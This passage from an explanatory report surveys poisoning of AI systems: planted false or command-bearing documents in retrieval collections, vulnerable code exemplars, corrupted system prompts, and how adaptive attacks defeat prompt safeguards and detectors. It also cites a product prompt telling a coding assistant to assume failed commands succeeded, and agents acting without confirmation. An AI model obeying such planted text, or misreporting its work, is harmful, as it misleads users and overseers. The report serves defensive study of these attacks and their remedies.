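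| Planted text | Original collection | Five correct passages added | Thirty correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% correct | 98% correct | 98% correct |
| Falsehoods | 27% / 62% | 65% / 11% | 89% / 3% |
| Commands | 2% / 94% | 77% / 16% | 90% / 8% |
| Claims that the correct answer is out of date | 4% / 88% | 36% / 50% | 74% / 20% |

In the original collection, commands probably made the model less accurate than it would have been without retrieval. With commands, it answered only 2% of the questions correctly. It still answered 27% correctly when nearly all the retrieved documents contained falsehoods, which suggests that it could answer many of the questions on its own. Confirming that retrieval lowered accuracy would require testing the model on the same questions without documents.

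Adding correct passages weakened the attacks for different reasons. With five added, commands made up only about one of the five retrieved passages on average. Falsehoods still made up more than two, but the model gave the false answer only 11% of the time, so the correct passages must often have outweighed them. Claims that the correct answer was out of date also made up about two, yet they succeeded 50% of the time. Unlike a plain falsehood, which leaves the model to choose between conflicting passages, such a claim explains why the other passages disagree with it.

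The expanded collections probably exaggerate this protection. A language model wrote the added passages, and Zhang and colleagues put the targeted question at the start of each one, which made the passages very easy to retrieve. The town's website is unlikely to have thirty such pages about the library's Saturday closing time. It may have only one, and five planted pages could then fill most of the places. For a question about the capital of Hungary, the planted pages would have to compete with many more pages that give the correct answer.

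Collection size by itself offers little protection. NQ's original collection has about 2.7 million passages, but planted falsehoods still made up nearly all of the five passages retrieved for each question. The number of genuine passages that closely match the question matters much more than the number about other subjects.

### How much can one document do?

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also planted one document per question. Each document presented the false answer as a recent correction to accepted knowledge. Across three datasets and four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. But the collections were much smaller than the full datasets, and all 100 planted documents for a dataset went into the same collection.

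| Dataset | Genuine passages | Planted documents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 61–63% |

In the NQ test, almost half the collection was false. The adversary wrote only one document for each question, but planted documents filled an average of 47% of the five retrieved places, or more than two per question. Some of them must have been written for other questions. These might have helped the attack by making similar claims or simply by displacing genuine passages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one false document.

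MS MARCO is a better test because only about 1% of its collection was false. The model received at least one planted document for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. If every success depended on a planted document, the models gave the adversary's answer in more than 90% of the cases where they received one. This is good evidence that one planted document can be enough to mislead a small model once the retriever selects it.

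Lu and colleagues report that their attack matched or beat the strongest alternative in every test, by up to 11 points, but their own results suggest that differences of this size are unreliable. The attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 88% of NQ questions in the main test but only 71% in a later comparison of retrievers, with the same stated model, retriever and settings. They acknowledge that each figure comes from a single run, that different runs may have used different questions, and that they didn't fix exact model versions.

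In tests on HotpotQA collections of up to 100,000 genuine passages, the attack's success varied less with collection size than an older attack's did. The largest collection contained less than 2% of the full dataset's passages.

### Poisoned examples for code

In code generation, a planted document can be a working function that has a security flaw but contains no command or false statement. The model uses the function as an example, so the attack resembles the poisoned exemplars that Guo and Cai put in system prompts. For instance, if a retrieved example calls the C function `gets`, which reads input without checking whether it fits in the available memory, the model may use `gets` in its own code.

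In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models with two retrievers. Their dataset contains 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each in a vulnerable and a secure version. When the adversary knew what the programmer would request, one poisoned example made about 48% of CodeLlama's programs vulnerable. When the adversary had to guess the request, planting vulnerable code equal to 20% of the collection made about 36% of the model's programs vulnerable.

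Models also write vulnerable code without poisoned examples, so the effect of poisoning is the difference between 48% and the rate with a clean collection. The dataset may make it unusually easy for the adversary to get vulnerable code retrieved. It includes a vulnerable version of each requested function, and because a security fix often changes only a few lines, a retriever may have little basis for ranking the secure version higher. Most requests from programmers won't have such a close match in a public collection.

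Giving the models more examples improved their code but also introduced more flaws. With one of the retrievers, moving from one retrieved example to three increased vulnerabilities by 6.5%. A developer who measured only whether the programs worked could conclude that the extra examples helped. HumanEval, the programming test in Guo and Cai's study, would also miss these vulnerabilities.

*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) reports that one poisoned item per targeted request can lead models to write vulnerable Java and C code, even when such items make up less than 0.7% of the collection. In the test where the adversary had to guess the requests, the share was 20%. Knowing what programmers will ask for therefore seems to matter more than planting a lot of bad code, although the two studies used different collections and methods.

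### Splitting, rephrasing and ranking

Many laboratory tests make retrieval easier for the adversary than it would be in practice. They add short documents whole and ask the exact question the adversary expected. Deployed systems usually split documents into chunks, which can separate a false claim from the words that help the system retrieve it or make it believable. Users also phrase their questions in many ways. The adversary might expect "When does the library close on Saturdays?", but someone may ask "Can I return a book this Saturday afternoon?"

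*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks under more realistic conditions, with 128-token chunks and three retrieved passages per question. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the best existing attack succeeded 54% of the time against Llama3-8B when the wording matched exactly. Rephrasing the questions reduced the success of existing attacks by a further 40–50%. If the best attack lost as much, its success rate would fall to about 30%.

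But rephrasing is not a dependable defence. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write planted text that still works after splitting and rephrasing. The planted text succeeded 88% of the time with the original wording, and rephrasing the questions reduced this by only 7%. Without training for these conditions, the text still reached the answering model for 91% of the questions, but its success rate fell to about 60%. The drop came more from text that reached the model without changing its answer than from text that never reached it.

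Reranking, in which a second program reorders the retrieved passages by relevance, lowered the new attack's success rate only to 78%. A planted page about Saturday closing times is false but still relevant to the question, so a relevance score gives little reason to reject it.

Some of the test questions give the model little to check the retrieved text against. One asks which house "now" has the ball in a game of Quidditch, and the answer depends on which moment in the story the question refers to. A model can't settle this from general knowledge, so a confident false statement may mislead it more easily than it would on most factual questions. The same could be true of Hu and colleagues' test, which used a personal web page for an invented academic. The model couldn't have learned about this person in training, and no other page contradicted the false text they added where visitors couldn't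 see it. With that text in place, the system could answer only two of the 40 questions it had previously answered correctly.

Zhang and colleagues found that attacks were less effective in conversations where the software rewrote each question using the earlier turns, probably because the new wording no longer matched the planted text. Systems that search only when they need to were also more robust, because they read fewer planted documents. Many other complex designs remained vulnerable because they still answer from whatever they retrieve.

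Filtering can restore much of the accuracy. In the same benchmark, TrustRAG, a defence that combines filtering with other changes to the system, raised accuracy on NQ from 27% to 68% when the retrieved text contained planted falsehoods, and from 2% to 72% when it contained commands. The clean score was 82%, so TrustRAG recovered 75% and 88% of the lost accuracy, respectively. A simpler filter that looks for unnatural wording made almost no difference.

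Laboratory success rates therefore don't transfer directly to a working system. Researchers usually assume that the adversary has already planted the document and knows which question to target. The chance of planting it depends on who can edit the collection, and the chance of knowing the question depends on how predictable the users are. Where both assumptions hold, the danger is greatest for questions that few genuine documents answer and that the model can't answer from memory. Corrupted retrieval instructions are also most dangerous when the model can't answer from memory.

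## Can prompts serve as safeguards when other instructions may be corrupted?

Developers already rely heavily on prompts to protect users. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and found at least one protective instruction, such as an order not to make things up, in 87 of them. The average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025. The audit did not test whether the models obeyed them.

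The advantages of prompt safeguards are mostly practical. A few added sentences cost almost nothing, take effect with the next question and require no retraining. A developer can add them to a commercial model without access to its internals, and can remove them within minutes if they cause trouble. However, the safeguard is part of the same input as the text it is meant to guard against. Its value therefore depends on which parts of that input the adversary can change, and on whether the adversary has prepared for it.

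### Repeating the original instructions

In the later version of *System Prompt Poisoning*, Li, Guo and Cai tested a safeguard called "Explicit Reminder" on Gemini-2.5-flash. Before each MATH problem, the user's message repeated the clean system prompt and told the model to follow it strictly. Accuracy stayed near zero under all three kinds of poisoning, whether the system prompt was explicit or implicit.

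They conclude that the model treats the system prompt as the final authority and ignores a reminder at the user level. That can't be the full explanation, because the reminder also failed in runs with an implicit prompt. An implicit prompt has no separate field, so the reminder and the poisoned instructions probably had the same formal rank in those runs.

Another possible reason is that the reminder only repeated the developer's original instructions, which were still in the poisoned prompt. It didn't identify the worked examples as wrong, and a model that treats those examples as a guide to what the developer wants can follow them while also trying to follow the original prompt.

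The defence also requires a trustworthy copy of the clean prompt, but an application that has one could send it in place of the poisoned version. A reminder makes more sense when the bad text enters after the application has sent its prompt, as with the poisoned chat templates described earlier, or when it arrives in a retrieved document. Li, Guo and Cai took the technique from work by Yi and colleagues on indirect prompt injection, where the system prompt is sound. They tested no other defence and caution that their conclusion applies only to this one.

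### Checking the references before answering

A more elaborate prompt did help against corrupted references. In *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025) asked models to assess passages before using them. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions from Natural Questions fell from 60% to 3% when one of its ten passages contained an injected command. With the new prompt, its accuracy under the same attack was 50%.

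The method numbers the passages in an ordinary retrieval prompt, tells the model to identify the relevant ones and then the most reliable of those, and adds a line of reasoning to each worked example. In the library case, an example might state that passages 1 and 3 are relevant, that passage 1 is the most reliable, and that the answer will therefore use only passage 1. The model imitates this pattern and names its sources before it gives a closing time. A developer needs only a few examples and can create their unreliable passages by adding invented text.

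*Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs* (Wang, 2025) gives the full results for 18 models. Each model answered 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from RealTime QA, with ten passages per question. The last passage contained either a command or a false account that supported a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy for five of the models on Natural Questions.

| Model | Clean passages | Command, ordinary prompt | Command, defensive prompt | Falsehood, ordinary prompt | Falsehood, defensive prompt |
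|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 3% | 50% | 49% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 16% | 51% | 45% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 5% | 33% | 41% | 48% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58% | 6% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 60% | 63% | 65% | 60% |

The command lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 57 points, and the defensive prompt restored 47 of them, a recovery fraction of 82%. Each score is based on 100 questions, so chance can't explain a gain of that size, though it could explain most of the differences in the last two columns. Across all 18 models and both datasets, the method raised accuracy by an average of 25.2 points against commands and 12.2 points against falsehoods. Accuracy with clean passages rose by 1.3 points on average, so the method did little harm there.

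The defensive prompt helped some models very little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost so little accuracy to either attack that there was almost none to restore. Phi-3.5-mini is more worrying. On RealTime QA, a single falsehood cut its accuracy from 67% to 9%, and the defensive prompt raised it only to 14%. A small model may imitate the check without being able to judge which passage to trust.

The scoring also makes some results look better than they are. A response counts as correct if it mentions a right answer and as a successful attack if it mentions the adversary's answer, so it can count as both. With the defensive prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku was 70% accurate against falsehoods on RealTime QA, while the attack succeeded 48% of the time. These figures total 118%, so at least 18 of the 100 responses must have mentioned both answers, which is not much help to a reader.

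Nine of the ten passages in these tests were genuine, so the models had plenty to compare the false one with. An adversary who plants most of the passages removes that advantage, as the experiments on planted documents showed. The corrupted passage also always came last, so the tests didn't measure how well the method works when that passage appears elsewhere.

### Why did one prompt work and the other fail?

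The defensive prompt gave a procedure with worked examples, while the reminder only restated the task. The defensive prompt was also part of the developer's instructions, which the adversary could not alter. The reminder conflicted with governing instructions that the adversary had already corrupted.

Tests of a third prompt suggest that the second difference matters more. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, a reminder much like the one that failed for Li, Guo and Cai. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The benchmark's standard attacks, which are placed in the material the agent reads, had success rates as low as 1%. So a simple reminder seems able to work when the instructions above it are sound.

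This comparison is limited because the models and tasks were different, and the 1% figure doesn't show how often the same attacks would have succeeded without the reminder. A cleaner test would try both the reminder and the checking procedure on the same model and problems, with the corruption first in the system prompt and then in a retrieved passage.

To adapt the checking procedure to a poisoned system prompt, the user's message could ask the model to solve each worked example itself and disregard any it finds to be wrong. This is more specific than "Let's think step by step", which left accuracy near zero when a user tried it. Gemini can solve most MATH problems, so it should be able to find the errors. If accuracy recovered, a good procedure could make up for a corrupted system prompt. If accuracy stayed near zero, developers would have good reason to doubt that any wording in the user's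 message can help.

Even a positive result would show only that a defensive prompt can protect the text that ranks below it. The prompt is itself part of the governing instructions, so an adversary who can edit those instructions can delete it or change its examples to name the false passage as the reliable one.

### When the adversary knows about the defence

The results so far come from static tests, in which researchers try a fixed set of attacks not designed with the defence in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and revises each attempt based on the result of the last. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

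Prompt-level safeguards did badly. Attacks' success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against both Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text and tells the model to give it special attention. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people found 178 successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching and 265 on Spotlighting. A third safeguard was a prompt that a program had optimised to stop a model from answering harmful requests. Two kinds of automated attack beat it 96% and 98% of the time.

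Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting both assume that planted text misleads a model by distracting it from the user's task, so they put more emphasis on that task. But planted text can present the adversary's aim as part of that task, and the extra emphasis then does not expose it.

Safeguards outside the prompt that depend on a model's judgement were also weak. Training models on known attacks did not protect them against new ones. Of four separate detectors, which classify text as safe or unsafe, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attempts.

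Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, not to measure how much effort it took. A success rate of 95% therefore applies to a determined adversary with time to experiment. A prompt that stops casual attempts may still be worth including because it uses few tokens, provided nobody relies on it to stop determined attackers.

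An adversary who keeps trying can also defeat a defence that blocks nearly every attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an adversary who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Chain-of-defensive-thought has not faced an adaptive test of this kind, so GPT-4o's 50% applies only to attackers who didn't know about the defense. Related evidence is discouraging. In *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), common prompts telling a model to check its context cut the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. But when a tampered retriever delivered instructions designed to overcome such prompts, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

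### What official guidance recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to assume that some attacks will get through. David C, a technical director at the centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC blog post from December 2025 that compares language models with databases. For years, attackers typed commands into web forms and databases executed them. Developers largely solved this problem by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

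He accepts that marking some text as data makes attacks harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He mainly recommends limiting what the system can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. He endorses the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

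He says the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, also ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language model applications should consider.

Later guidance on agents gives similar advice. In May 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, the United States and New Zealand jointly published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC New Zealand, 2026). It warns against giving agents excessively broad access to data and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. DIGIT reports that the NCSC has also told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into models, and to add technical controls and monitoring where a failure would be too damaging. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists similar measures,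 such as running agents in isolated environments and keeping audit logs.

This advice only partly fits a poisoned system prompt. The rule about privileges still applies, so a developer who copies a prompt from a sharing site should give the resulting assistant no more access than a stranger would get. Monitoring is less useful here. David C expects attackers to reveal themselves through failed attempts as they refine an attack, but someone preparing a poisoned template can refine it on their own account, where the victim cannot see the failed attempts.

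The larger gap is that these controls limit a model's actions, while the experiments on mathematics and code test its answers. A tutor that can't send email or delete files can still wrongly tell a pupil that 84 minus 59 is 26. Protecting the answers requires checking the prompt's text or the model's output.

### Verifying that the prompt has not changed

Li, Guo and Cai propose that developers verify the system prompt with a checksum or a cryptographic signature. A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a text, and changing a single character of the text almost certainly changes the string. The developer records the checksum of the approved prompt, and the application recalculates it before using the prompt. If the two differ, the application does not run.

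The recorded value must be stored where the adversary can't reach it. If McKinsey had kept checksums in the same database as its assistant's system prompts, an intruder with the write access CodeWall described could have replaced both. A signature avoids this problem because creating a valid one requires a secret key, which the developer can store elsewhere. In the Grok incident of May 2025, a signature would have blocked the unauthorised edit only if whoever made the edit could not sign the new version.

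If the application verifies the prompt only at startup, it will miss an adversary's later changes. The safest time to check is just before the text goes to the model, after the software has added any exemplars. A poisoned chat template can still insert its instruction after this check, so the template needs to be checked separately.

This method only establishes that the prompt is the one somebody approved. If a developer downloads a poisoned template, approves it and records its checksum, the checksum will match every time. The same is true of a prompt from an optimiser that an adversary misled. Li, Guo and Cai did not test any of their proposals, but the limits of checksums follow from how they work.

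### Reading the prompt

Someone therefore has to examine the prompt before approving it. The audit of 88 products shows how such a review can work. Lin and colleagues collected leaked or published system prompts from six online repositories and checked their authenticity by comparing copies across repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked passages that might protect or harm users, and six trained annotators reviewed its suggestions. Three experts made the final decisions, labelling an instruction as problematic only if all three agreed.

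They found at least one problematic instruction in 34 of the products (38.6%). One prompt told a coding assistant that, if a command did not produce the expected output, it should assume the command had succeeded and carry on. No attack on that product was known, but the instruction could easily cause wrong results. The most common kind of problem concerned users' control over the system, such as agents acting without asking for confirmation.

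Requiring the experts to agree unanimously makes false positives less likely, but it may also have led them to miss some real problems. The figure applies to products whose prompts were leaked or published, which may differ from other products. The paper also reports its totals inconsistently, giving 3,249 instructions in the abstract but 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages in the body.

A more serious limitation of the audit as a defence against poisoning is that it leaves out instructions that define the product's main function. In a mathematics tutor, these would probably include the problem-solving method and the worked examples. The auditors were looking for deception, manipulation and similar harms. They would probably flag an order to give wrong answers, but the decimal exemplars, which reach right answers by an unsound method, would be outside the scope of their search.

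Li, Guo and Cai suggest a different audit, in which a trusted language model checks the facts and logic in every exemplar. The poisoned text could influence the auditing model, just as it influences the model it was written for. A developer could reduce that risk by giving the auditor only the question from each exemplar and comparing its solution with the exemplar's. For the decimal exemplars, the auditor could apply the stated method to a few new pairs, and a single pair like 7.8 and 7.18 would show that the method is wrong.

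Longer prompts are harder to review, and the average system prompt in the audit grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 in 2025. A reviewer now has to find a single bad exemplar in much more text. An audit works best combined with a signature, which confirms that the audited version is the one in use. Outsiders could not confirm this from the prompts xAI published.

### How many test questions are enough?

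A developer can also ignore the wording and test what the prompt does. If poisoning affects a fraction f of the questions that users ask, and the developer draws n test questions at random from the same population, the probability that none of them is affected is

P(miss) = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a prompt corrupts one answer in a thousand (f = 0.001), a developer who tries 100 questions (n = 100) has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of seeing nothing wrong. On a service that handles 100,000 questions a day, the same prompt would produce about 100 wrong answers a day.

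Setting P(miss) to 5% and solving for n gives the number of questions needed to include at least one affected question 95% of the time:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For small values of f, this is roughly 3/f.

| Fraction of questions affected | Chance that 100 questions all miss it | Questions needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero | 5 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
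| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The attacks that pushed Gemini's score below 3% would be obvious after a handful of questions. Selective poisoning of the kind Pham and Le studied in *PARASITE* is much harder to find this way.

A developer who draws an affected question still has to notice that its answer is wrong for an unusual reason. Gemini misses about 7% of MATH problems even with a clean prompt. If poisoning spoiled another 1% of the questions at random, its score would fall from 93.2% to about 92.3%. The test would need about 2,800 questions before a drop that small equalled the 95% margin of error, compared with 299 to draw one affected question.

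The developer can do better by comparing individual answers. If the model reliably solved a problem with the old prompt and reliably fails it with the new one, that problem deserves attention even when the total score barely changes. Running each question several times helps separate a lasting change from the model's ordinary randomness.

The formula also assumes that the test questions resemble what users ask and that the adversary can't predict them. If the damage depends on a secret phrase and no test question contains it, the effective value of f is zero and no number of questions will reveal the attack. An adversary who knows the test questions can leave those answers intact, so developers should keep some questions private and replace them from time to time. They can also improve on random sampling by testing the answers that would do the most harm if wrong, such as drug doses in a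 medical assistant, since an adversary may well target those.

### Checking the answers themselves

Tests before release cover only a sample of answers, whereas a check on each answer covers what users receive. Such a check also works whatever caused the error. A program that runs a model's code against a set of tests will reject a broken function whether the fault came from a poisoned system prompt, a planted document or an ordinary mistake. In mathematics, software can substitute a proposed root into the equation or recalculate a sum.

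Where no such program exists, a second model can answer the same question and the application can compare the results. The second model must not share the corrupted material. Under the same system prompt, it will probably make the same mistakes, and if it reads the same planted page about the library, it will repeat that the doors close at one o'clock. A different supplier, a separately stored prompt and another source of documents each make a shared error less likely.

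Even a fairly good check can't make a badly poisoned system useful. Suppose a check catches 95% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. These rates are hypothetical, but the accuracies below are Gemini's on MATH with a clean prompt and under direct contradiction.

| System prompt | Accuracy before the check | Share of answers rejected | Accuracy of the answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
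| Clean | 93.2% | 11% | 99.6% |
| Direct contradiction | 0.8% | 94% | 13% |

Under the poisoned prompt, most of the answers that pass the check are still wrong because so many of the answers are wrong. The rejection rate is the more useful signal. If it jumped from 11% to 94%, the developer would know within minutes that something had broken, and the right response would be to suspend the service and inspect its prompt. Selective poisoning would barely change that rate, but the check would still stop 95% of the affected answers if it worked as well on those questions as on others.

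A check protects only against the errors it tests for. The experiments with vulnerable code examples showed that a function can pass every test of its behaviour and still contain a security flaw, so code needs a separate security scan. Some answers have no easy check. A program can test a root by substituting it into the equation, but to verify a library's closing time, it needs another reliable record of the hours, or someone has to call the library.
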